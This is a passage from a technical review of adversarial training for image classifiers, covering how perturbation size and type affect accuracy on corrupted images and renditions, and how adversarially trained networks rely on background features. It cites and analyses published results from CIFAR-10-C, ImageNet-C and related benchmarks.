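
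## Changing the size and kind of the perturbation, 2018 to 2026

In 2020 researchers still disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corrupted images. Ford and colleagues had measured a gain on CIFAR-10-C. But in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks released by other groups and found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152. Excluding the noise corruptions, accuracy still fell by 10 and 12 points.

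One network, an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations (single patterns that have to fool the network on every image), was slightly more accurate than its standard counterpart, at 22.2% compared with 21.1%. With the noise corruptions excluded, it was slightly less accurate.

The groups that released these networks chose the norm and radius of the perturbation to make them resist attacks. The same perturbation isn't necessarily best for a network that has to handle images with snow. Several groups have since kept worst-case training but changed the perturbation.

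### A smaller radius

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C was about 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. The smaller radius lowered accuracy on clean images only from 95.1% to 93.3%, so the drop from clean to corrupted images shrank from about 20 points to 11. At 8/255, the network loses so much accuracy on clean images that its accuracy on corrupted images ends up slightly below that of standard training.

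Their results for ℓ2 training show how much the best radius depends on the corruption:

| CIFAR-10-C corruption | Standard | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
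| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The best average comes at a radius of 0.1, a fifth of what leaderboards use. The best radius for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, is ten times larger than the best radius for frost. Results on fog and low contrast get worse from the smallest radius onwards.

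In these experiments, lower standard accuracy explains only about 3 of the 11 points lost in the fog row at ε = 0.1. Standard accuracy at this ε is 93.6%, which is 1.5 points below the standard network's. If accuracy in fog followed standard accuracy with a slope near 1 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, this network would score about 86% in fog, but it scored 77.5%. The rest of the loss must come from something more specific to fog.

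Training with a ball of radius 0.1 helps on corrupted images even though they lie much farther from the originals, at average Euclidean distances from 0.43 for the faintest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightening. For noise, Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula helps explain why. At σ = 0.1, moving the nearest error from 0.1 to 0.2 away reduces the share of noisy copies the classifier gets wrong from 16% to 2%. Kireev and colleagues think a similar mechanism may be at work for other corruptions, but they don't have a proof.

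Radius explains only part of the disagreement between Ford and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues. With adversarial training at radius 8/255 on the same dataset, Ford and colleagues' network gained nearly 5 points, while Kireev and colleagues saw a slight loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and different training settings.

The gain nearly disappears on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, the best ℓ∞ radius raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best ℓ2 radius raised it to 48.4%. For comparison, repeated runs of one of the paper's methods on CIFAR-10 varied by about 0.2 points. A well-chosen radius seems to avoid the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw on ImageNet but add little benefit. The search required too much compute to repeat on the full dataset.

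Kireev and colleagues picked each radius by its accuracy on the test corruptions, which could make the results look better than they should. But when they picked the radius using four other corruptions, they got the same one in all but one case, and in that case the accuracy on the test corruptions did not change.

They also report better calibration, meaning that the network's confidence more closely matches how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C, the average mismatch fell from 16.6% with standard training to 10.8% at 1/255. On ImageNet-100, it rose from 10.0% to 12.4% with ℓ∞ training and fell slightly, to 9.4%, with ℓ2 training. Calibration alone is a weak reason to prefer a network, since a network that gave every class the same probability would be perfectly calibrated on balanced data but couldn't tell the classes apart.

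Training at a small radius leaves a network less resistant to stronger attacks than training at a larger one. The tuned CIFAR-10 networks withstand small ℓ2 attacks much better than a standard network does, but Kireev and colleagues note that adversarial robustness does not extend far beyond the training radius. A network trained at 1/255 to handle corrupted images is therefore unlikely to have much protection at 8/255.

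### Random noise as a rival

If tiny worst-case changes help mainly by making a network tolerate noise, one could simply train on noise. Ford and colleagues had tried this with mixed results, and Kireev and colleagues found a likely reason. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Training on noisy images therefore minimises an average over a thin shell around each image:

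$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\sqrt{d}}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

With σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the shell has a radius of about 2.8. The average leaves out everything inside the shell, including the clean image at its centre. Adversarial training minimises the maximum loss over a full ball, from the clean image out to the boundary.

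Kireev and colleagues trained a network with σ = 0.05 noise on every image and measured its loss at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on images with little or no noise than on images with about as much noise as in training. They call this σ-overfitting. Adversarially trained networks did not show it, possibly because their perturbations are much smaller.

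Kireev and colleagues reduced this overfitting by adding noise to only half of each training batch, as Rusak and colleagues had done. The change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0% and standard accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. On ImageNet-100 it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 46.7% to 55.2% but lowered standard accuracy from 86.4% to 83.8%. Some overfitting remained on ImageNet-100, where the loss at σ = 0.2 was about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45.

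Training with Gaussian noise scored 85.0%, which weakens the case for adversarial training because Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ2 network scored 83.4%. They print the noise results in grey and exclude them from the ranking because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions and training on it also helps with the other two kinds of noise. That is a fair objection, and their breakdown by corruption allows a comparison without all three. On the remaining twelve, standard training averages 80.1%, training with noise on half of each batch 83.9%, and ℓ2 adversarial training 83.8%. The advantage of noise training over adversarial training therefore comes almost entirely from the noise corruptions, but adversarial training has no advantage on the others either.

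On ImageNet, training with noise appears to improve robustness to corruption more than adversarial training does. Rusak and colleagues continued training a trained ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 noise on half of each batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and on the corruptions other than noise it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Standard accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. These gains are much larger than the 0.9 points from ℓ2 adversarial training, though the comparison is loose because that result used a smaller network and 100 classes.

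Rusak and colleagues then introduced adversarial noise training, which brings back the worst case in a different form. A small generator network learns to turn random numbers into noise that makes the classifier fail, while the classifier learns to withstand that noise. The generator treats every pixel separately, and the noise has a fixed overall length. The generator can therefore vary how the noise is distributed, for example as a few strong specks or many weak ones, but it cannot produce a pattern that fits a particular image. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier can still withstand them.

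The resulting ResNet-50 scored 51.1% on ImageNet-C and 47.7% without the noise corruptions, slightly more than when trained with Gaussian noise. When trained without the earlier generators, it scored 48.9% on ImageNet-C. A variant in which neighbouring pixels can vary together did better on snow, which the learned noise resembles. Combined with stylised training images, that variant reached 52.6% on ImageNet-C and 50.6% without the noise corruptions.

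Training on this kind of worst case gives little protection against attacks. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, Rusak and colleagues measured an accuracy of 18.1% for the standard network, 28.1% after Gaussian noise training, 28.6% after adversarial noise training and 58.5% after ordinary adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 60.5% on clean images, compared with about 75% for the other three.

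### Distances based on perception

Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how badly a corruption damages a picture. On CIFAR-10-C, the heaviest fog shifts an image by a distance of 10.2 on average and the strongest brightening shifts it by 12.95, yet networks classify the brightened images much more accurately. For elastic distortion, the distance falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as the corruption gets more severe.

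Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images inside a neural network instead. It measures how far apart their features are in several layers:

$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l \, \|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here φ_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and the weights α_l come from people's judgements about which images look alike. The LPIPS distance from the original image is 0.33 for the heaviest fog but only 0.13 for the strongest brightening. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracked a standard network's error rate better than Euclidean distance for every family of corruption except noise.

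Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi built a defence on this distance in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Their perceptual adversarial training searches for the most harmful image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. It aims to protect a network against kinds of attack not used in its training, since the images that look similar to the original should include many that those attacks produce. The search takes a lot of computation because the distance is itself the output of a network and there is no simple way to project an image back within the limit. One version of the attack subtracts a penalty from the loss when the image exceeds the distance limit, and tries several sizes of penalty.

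Kireev and colleagues tested Fast PAT, the faster training version, on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C it did slightly worse than ℓ2 training. (Their main table gives 80.6%, but the accuracies they list for the five severities average 82.4%.) It took 9.4 hours to train, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet-100 they used the released Fast PAT network, a ResNet-50, without tuning its radius. It scored 71.5% on clean images and 45.2% on corrupted ones, while their standard ResNet-18 scored 86.6% and 47.5%. At the highest severity, however, Fast PAT scored 29.1% and the ResNet-18 25.4%, so a large perceptual radius can apparently be worth the lower clean accuracy when the corruption is severe enough.

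Their own method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids the expensive search. It adds perturbations directly to the features in several layers, each within its own ℓ2 bound, and drops the requirement that some actual image should produce those features. For a single layer φ followed by the rest of the network h, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\tilde{\delta}\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\left(h(\phi(x) + \tilde{\delta}),\, y\right)$$

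One gradient step is enough, and training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 hours. Dropping the requirement makes the problem easier for the attacker, since the perturbed features may correspond to no picture at all, but the resulting networks resisted actual LPIPS attacks better than those trained with Fast PAT or ℓ2 perturbations. (The radii in this comparison were the best ones for corrupted images, so Fast PAT was not at its strongest as a defence.)

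RLAT reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, slightly better than ℓ2 training. It seems more useful as an addition to other methods. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-C from 52.3% to 54.8% and left standard accuracy unchanged. Adding it to the strongest form of AugMix, which also penalises differences between the predictions for several versions of an image, raised ImageNet-100-C accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered standard accuracy by 1.3 points.

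Training with small radii did not improve accuracy on renditions such as paintings and toys. On the ImageNet-R images from these 100 classes, accuracy was 33.2% for standard, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, and 33.1% for RLAT. On ImageNet-A, the results ranged from 5.0% to 6.3%. Fast PAT scored 34.6% on ImageNet-R despite being 15 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues' large gains on renditions also came from networks built to resist attacks. These results suggest that a radius small enough to preserve standard accuracy is also too small to improve accuracy on renditions, although Fast PAT's larger architecture may account for some of its lead. RLAT did help when combined with stylised training images, raising accuracy on renditions from 35.1% to 37.0%.

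### Separate normalisation for attacked images

AdvProp, which did well on ImageNet-R in Taori and colleagues' tests, keeps the usual kind of perturbation and changes how training uses it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, started from the observation that clean and attacked images produce different features inside a network. They suspected that this causes trouble in batch normalisation, a step that most convolutional networks apply after each layer:

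$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \cdot \gamma + \beta$$

In this formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a feature over the current batch of images, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. If a batch mixes clean and attacked images, the mean and standard deviation fit neither group.

AdvProp trains a network with two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. Both kinds of image share all the other weights. For each batch, the procedure generates the attacked images using the auxiliary set, then updates the weights to lower the sum of the losses on the clean and attacked images. It discards the auxiliary set after training.

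On EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, standard accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, relative to AlexNet, fell from 59.4 to 52.9, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. The best attack strength again depended on the network, with standard accuracy highest at a radius of 1/255 for the smallest EfficientNet and 4/255 for the largest.

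The separate layers account for only part of this improvement. When Xie and colleagues trained the same network on clean and attacked images with a single shared set of these layers, standard accuracy was 85.1%, the corruption error was 56.0, and accuracy on ImageNet-A was 40.4%. About half the improvement on corruptions therefore came from mixing the two kinds of image at a modest radius. The separate layers mattered much more on ResNet-50, where a single set lowered standard accuracy by 3.2 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.4. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues measured 82.9% accuracy for AdvProp and 82.7% for plain ℓ∞ training at a tuned radius, though AdvProp's standard accuracy was 1.4 points higher.

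AdvProp improves accuracy on some shifts that were not modelled in training. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) retrained ResNet-50, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 36.3% to 42.3%. But AdvProp helps very little on new photographs, as Taori and colleagues had found.

AdvProp with the usual five attack steps takes seven times the compute of ordinary training, because each image needs one pass per attack step, one for the attacked copy and one for the clean image. When Mei and colleagues cut AdvProp from 105 rounds through the data to 15 to match the compute of ordinary training, accuracy fell to 66.8% on ordinary photographs and 31.7% on ImageNet-R, both worse than with no attacks. Their lighter version attacks only a small share of each batch, takes one step and reuses the attack's gradients to update the weights. With the same compute as ordinary training, it reached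 76.5% on ordinary photographs and 38.2% on ImageNet-R, keeping about a third of AdvProp's gain on renditions.

Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, did measure it, for a ResNet-18 trained in the same way on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They also separated the two things that AdvProp duplicates, the batch statistics (μ and σ) and the learned scale and shift (γ and β):

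| What the network has two sets of | Set used in testing | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.1% | 7.0% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | Clean | 94.9% | 0.1% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | Adversarial | 82.8% | 46.2% |
| Scale and shift only | Clean | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Scale and shift only | Adversarial | 81.9% | 44.6% |
| Statistics only | Clean | 89.2% | 43.0% |
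| Statistics only | Adversarial | 85.5% | 43.0% |

The set that AdvProp keeps for testing has almost no robustness at this radius, and the set it discards has nearly all of it. Resistance to attack therefore doesn't explain why AdvProp networks do better on corrupted images and renditions. The two networks share all their convolutional weights, and the table shows that changing only the scale and shift of each feature is enough to move standard accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 45.

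These results go against Xie and colleagues' explanation. Separate scales and shifts do nearly as well as two full sets, even when clean and attacked images share their statistics. Zhang and colleagues also normalised attacked images with statistics from clean ones and still trained a robust network. They found that attacked images differ from clean ones about as much as images with random noise of the same size do. They propose instead that clean accuracy and robustness are separate tasks that each need some parameters of their own.

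In the "statistics only" rows, one network combines 89.2% standard accuracy with 43.0% robust accuracy, but the same arrangement had zero robust accuracy at a radius of 16/255 when tested with the clean statistics. With a single set of layers at 8/255, the network's accuracy was 49.8% under ten steps of PGD but only 7.0% under AutoAttack.

### From single images to whole distributions

A norm ball sets the same limit on how far each image can move. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead limited the average cost of moving images across the whole dataset. It considered every data distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the original, where the distance is the lowest average cost of moving the images of one distribution onto those of the other. If the cost is the squared Euclidean distance and the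 limit is an average of 0.25 per image, an attacker could move each of 100 images by 0.5, or move a single image by 5 and leave the other 99 unchanged.

Finding the worst such distribution directly is hard, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the limit with a price γ on movement:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z} \; L(\theta, z, y) - \gamma\, c(z, x)\right]$$

The inner search moves an image x to a new point z as long as the rise in the loss exceeds the penalty c(z, x). An image near the decision boundary may move a long way, while one far from it may hardly move. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the inner problem has a single peak that gradient steps can find. Sinha and colleagues prove that the procedure then achieves moderate robustness with little extra computation, and they can certify an upper limit on the loss for nearby distributions.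 Against imperceptible perturbations, the procedure matched or outperformed methods without such guarantees.

Whether a "distributional robustness" certificate covers natural shifts depends on how the method measures the size of a change. Even the lightest fog on CIFAR-10-C moves the average image by 2.8, so a guarantee for imperceptible changes would not cover it. Volpi and colleagues tried to go further in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018). According to Kireev and colleagues, their method used the same kind of penalty on both the pixels and the network's last layer. A distance between features allows a large change of colour or brightness if the network still represents the object in much the same way.

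Another option is to model the shift itself instead of limiting pixel distance. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Robey, Hassani and Pappas first train a generator G that redraws a picture under different conditions, such as snow or poor light, according to a few adjustable settings δ. Adversarial training then searches for the settings that maximize the loss L(θ, G(x, δ), y). Every picture in the search is plausible, however far it lies from the original in pixels. However, somebody has to know which condition to expect and collect examples of it, and a generator that has learned snow gives no particular reason to expect better results on embroidery or a new photographer's pictures.

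### Blocks and visual words

With vision transformers, researchers returned to perturbations that need no advance knowledge of the shift, but gave them more structure. Pyramid adversarial training, which Herrmann and colleagues introduced, builds the perturbation from patterns at several scales, from single pixels to large blocks:

$$\delta = \sum_{s} m_s \, C(\delta_s)$$

Each pattern δ_s has its own multiplier m_s, so coarse patterns can be stronger than fine ones, which lets the attack change the brightness of a whole region. C keeps each pattern within its bound. The training loss is the sum of the losses on the clean and attacked images, as in AdvProp.

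*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) replaces the separate attack on each image with one set of patterns for the whole dataset. Each weight update also produces the gradient used to improve the patterns, so the attack needs no extra passes. In one setting, this raised standard accuracy by 1.97 points, to 74.87%, in 26.6 hours of training, compared with a gain of 0.62 points in 36.5 hours for the original pyramid method. With a different augmentation and a starting accuracy of nearly 80%, universal patterns added only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Much of the benefit may therefore be ordinary regularisation, which a better training recipe already provides.

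Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, took their idea from language models, where adversarial training often improves accuracy. Text consists of discrete symbols, so an adversarial change to a sentence looks like a typing error somebody might make. To make similar changes to images, they used VQGAN, a network that represents an image as a grid of entries from a fixed codebook, or "visual words", and can turn the grid back into an image.

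Discrete adversarial training handles each image as follows:

1. VQGAN converts the image into visual words and back again.
2. The classifier computes the gradient of its loss on this reconstruction.
3. The procedure adds a small multiple of the gradient to the original image.
4. VQGAN converts the altered image, and some patches now fall closest to a different visual word.
5. The classifier trains on the resulting picture.

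The pixel changes have no norm limit, because the codebook restricts the result to patches that VQGAN can generate. Mao and colleagues treat the reconstruction as identical to the original to avoid computing gradients through VQGAN, which would more than triple the memory and computation. Inside a ResNet-50, the batch statistics of their altered images were much closer to those of clean images than those of ordinary adversarial examples were.

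| Network | Standard accuracy | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 76.5% | 63.2% → 65.0% | 36.2% → 41.9% | 76.7 → 74.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% → 77.1% | 63.6% → 65.1% | 46.8% → 47.9% | 53.6 → 50.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% → 81.5% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 39.5% → 47.3% | 54.5 → 44.7 |
| ViT-Huge, pretrained | 86.9% → 87.0% | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.1% → 65.6% | 33.9 → 31.4 |

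Standard accuracy and accuracy on each of these test sets rose in every case. Higher standard accuracy accounts for some of the gain on ImageNetV2. On the trend that Taori and colleagues fitted, each extra point of standard accuracy corresponds to about 1.3 points on ImageNetV2 in this range. Beyond that, the plain ResNet-50 gained about 1.3 points and ViT-B/16 gained 0.9, while the ResNet-50 that already used DeepAugment and AugMix and the pretrained ViT-Huge gained practically nothing. The first two gains are close to the margin of error for a test set of 10,000 images, although comparing two networks on the same images is somewhat more precise.

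The larger gains on renditions may come more from the visual words than from the attack. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) tested transformers that receive visual words as input, without any adversarial training. A transformer that received only VQGAN's words scored 48.8% on ImageNet-R, compared with 38.2% for one that received pixels. That gain is larger than the one Mao and colleagues report for ViT-B/16. The words-only transformer also did better on sketches (39.1% compared with 28.6%), but slightly worse on ImageNetV2 (66.5% compared with 67.3%) and on corrupted images. Turning a picture into visual words probably discards fine texture, which would help with sketches and do little for photographs. Giving the transformer both words and pixels improved all of these results, but it raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by only 0.7 points, about what its higher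 standard accuracy would predict.

Mao and colleagues report that discrete adversarial training raised the plain ResNet-50's accuracy from 12.2% to 30.7% under FGSM, and from 5.9% to 14.4% on a set of adversarial images made for other networks. Both tests are weak, so it is unclear how well networks trained this way resist attacks, and their accuracy under AutoAttack could be far lower.

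## Reliance on backgrounds and other spurious features, 2022 to 2026

The small perturbations used in adversarial training leave an image's background intact, such as the grass behind a cow. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that such training can even make a network rely more on the background. An attacker who can change an image only slightly does less damage to a network that uses many features, and the background is one more feature to use, even though it does not determine the label.

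Several earlier papers had blamed adversarial examples on spurious features, which would imply that adversarial training reduces models' reliance on those features. This disagreement is partly about terminology, since the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described are not spurious in the sense that a background is. Moayeri and colleagues accept that the spurious features in their tests may differ from those described in earlier papers.

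### What an attacker can do to a weighted sum

Suppose a linear model multiplies the inputs x by weights θ and adds up the results. An attacker who adds δ to the inputs changes the output by θ · δ, and the largest change available within the norm ball is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \theta \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|\theta\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The norm on the right is called the dual of the attacker's norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. An ℓ1 attacker has a limit on the total change across all inputs and does best by changing only the input with the largest absolute weight, so only that weight matters.

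Suppose a linear model has two inputs, a core feature and a spurious one, that both equal the target y in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) use only the core feature, and weights of (½, ½) use both equally. Both models predict y perfectly. But an ℓ2 attacker can shift the first model's output by ε and the second's by only 0.71ε, because the Euclidean length of (½, ½) is 0.71. An ℓ1 attacker can shift the second model's output by only 0.5ε. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift either model's output by ε, because the absolute weights add up to 1 in both cases, so spreading the weights makes no difference.

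The ℓ∞ result changes if the spurious feature is larger. If it equals 3y, weights of (0, ⅓) also predict y perfectly, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the output by only ε/3. Ignoring the core feature therefore makes the model three times harder to disturb. If the spurious feature were smaller than the core one, ignoring the spurious feature would be the best defence against an ℓ∞ attacker. Against an ℓ2 attacker, some weight on the spurious feature helps whatever its size.

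These gains last only as long as the correlation does. If the spurious feature has the opposite sign from the target in new data, the model with weights (1, 0) still predicts y, the one with weights (½, ½) always predicts 0, and the one with weights (0, ⅓) predicts −y.

In this example, ordinary training has no reason to prefer the core feature either, since every one of these models fits the training data perfectly. Moayeri and colleagues' theorem removes the tie. In their setting, the target is a weighted sum of the core features plus some random noise, and the spurious features are merely correlated with the core ones. All the features follow bell curves with covariance matrix Σ. The weights θ* that generate the target are zero on every spurious feature, and ordinary training with unlimited data finds exactly these weights. The theorem gives the average squared error under attack for any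 other weights θ:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta - \theta^*) + \sigma_w^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack, σ_w² is the variance of the noise, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The attacker can push the model's output further in the direction of its existing error, which adds ε‖θ‖_q to the size of the error. Squaring and averaging gives the formula, because a normally distributed error with mean zero has an average absolute value of c₁ times its standard deviation.

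With ε = 0, only σ_θ² remains, and θ* is the best choice. With a larger ε it can pay to accept a worse fit in return for a smaller dual norm. Suppose there is one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's radius is 0.5:

| Weights (core, spurious) | Error without attack | Error under ℓ2 attack | Error under ℓ∞ attack | Error without attack once the correlation is gone |
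|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.028 | 0.275 | 0.412 | 0.190 |
| (0.7, 0.1), spurious feature three times larger | 0.028 | 0.247 | 0.295 | 0.190 |

Moving some weight to the spurious feature nearly triples the ordinary error but lowers the error under an ℓ2 attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack, it lowers the error only if the spurious feature is larger. At a radius of 0.1, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.3) would raise the error under an ℓ2 attack from 0.036 to 0.054, so the best weights stay much closer to (1, 0).

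### From the theorem to a claim about training

The theorem gives the loss for any set of weights but does not say which weights are best. For that, Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss numerically in a model with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance by the spurious features' share of the squared weights:

$$\text{NFS}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \theta_i^2}{\sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

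where S is the set of spurious features. The share grew with ε for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks it grew only after they had scaled up the spurious features. They explain this as a game. If the model looks only at the core features, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker spends the whole budget on them, which leaves the spurious features untouched and therefore more attractive to the model. An ℓ∞ attacker can disturb every feature at no extra cost, so the spurious ones have no such advantage.

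Against a strong ℓ1 attacker, the share levels off at the proportion of spurious features. With 4 core features among 20, the formula gives 80%. The best model then spreads its weights almost evenly, largely regardless of how informative each feature is, because the damage from the attack depends only on the largest weight.

Moayeri and colleagues then simulated a shift by randomly changing how the spurious features relate to the rest. They compared two adversarially trained models, one restricted to the core features and one allowed to use all features. Before the shift, which model had the lower loss depended on the settings. The shift always degraded the unrestricted model more.

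Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge ways in which photographs differ from this setting. The theorem treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which is reasonable for an object and its background but not for a spurious colour that covers the object itself. It also assumes unlimited data. A deep network does not receive "grass" as a separate input of known size, so the ℓ∞ condition is hard to check in advance.

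### Twenty networks and two kinds of shift

Moayeri and colleagues tested networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet and released. The set includes 20 adversarially trained networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255, plus a standard version of each architecture. ResNet-50's standard accuracy falls from 75.8% without adversarial training to 56.1% at the largest ℓ2 radius and 54.5% at the largest ℓ∞ radius.

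Moayeri and colleagues first compared ImageNet-C with ObjectNet. Noise and blur in ImageNet-C damage both object and background but leave objects in their usual settings, whereas ObjectNet assigns backgrounds at random. Relative to their standard accuracy, all the networks did about equally well on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained ones did worse on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts performance under natural shifts only when those shifts break spurious correlations.

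The comparison is weaker than it looks because a ratio of accuracies does not fully adjust for lower standard accuracy. Suppose a standard ResNet-50 scored 35% on ObjectNet, which is 46% of its standard accuracy. If the trend has a slope near 1 on the logit scale that Taori and colleagues used, any network with a standard accuracy of 56.1% should score about 18% on ObjectNet, or 32% of its standard accuracy. The ratio would fall by nearly a third with no change in effective robustness. Taori and colleagues adjusted for standard accuracy using this trend and found no consistent effect on ObjectNet, though their results do not rule out a small loss.

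By the same reasoning, a constant ratio on ImageNet-C would put the adversarially trained networks above the trend. But Moayeri and colleagues counted only the noise, blur and digital corruptions, leaving out the weather group, which includes fog. ObjectNet also changes the object's viewpoint and rotation, so a network that doesn't rely on the background can still fail there because it doesn't recognise a chair from above.

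### Noise on the object or on the background

A more direct test is to damage one part of a picture and leave the rest alone. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had built a dataset for this called RIVAL10. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as birds, ships and trucks, with the outline of each object marked by hand. They added Gaussian noise either to the object or to everything around it and measured accuracy in each case. The relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of a network is

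$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

where a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so that networks with different tolerance for noise are comparable. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points, and the RFS is 0.33. A value near zero means that noise on the background does as much harm as noise on the object.

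ResNets trained against ℓ2 attacks had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of any group of networks that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested, far below standard ResNets. The researchers had expected the opposite. Lower accuracy can't easily explain the result, since every network scored above 90% on clean images after they retrained its last layer on the ten classes. Results were similar when they added noise of equal Euclidean length to the foreground and background, so that a large background would not receive more noise in total.

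Noise is still an indirect measure of what a network uses. A network that recognises a ship by its outline might lose little accuracy when noise covers the hull, whether or not it also uses the water. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues also ran a test without noise, in which they replaced backgrounds with plain grey. The adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy. However, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence the output, concentrated on the object to a similar degree for all the networks.

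In the larger set of 20 networks, Moayeri and colleagues found that RFS falls as the training radius grows, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the earlier study had found that the radius made little difference. They ran a similar test on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of photographs from all 1,000 classes and can be used without retraining the networks. In this test, ℓ2 training again reduced sensitivity to the core regions, but ℓ∞ training did not.

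They suggest that spurious features are "smaller" when there are 1,000 classes. Ten broad classes tend to have very different backgrounds, so it takes a large change to make one background resemble another, whereas among 1,000 classes some other class will have nearly the same background and a small change is enough. This conjecture fits the condition in their theory, but they did not measure the size of the features in either dataset.

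### Objects on the wrong background

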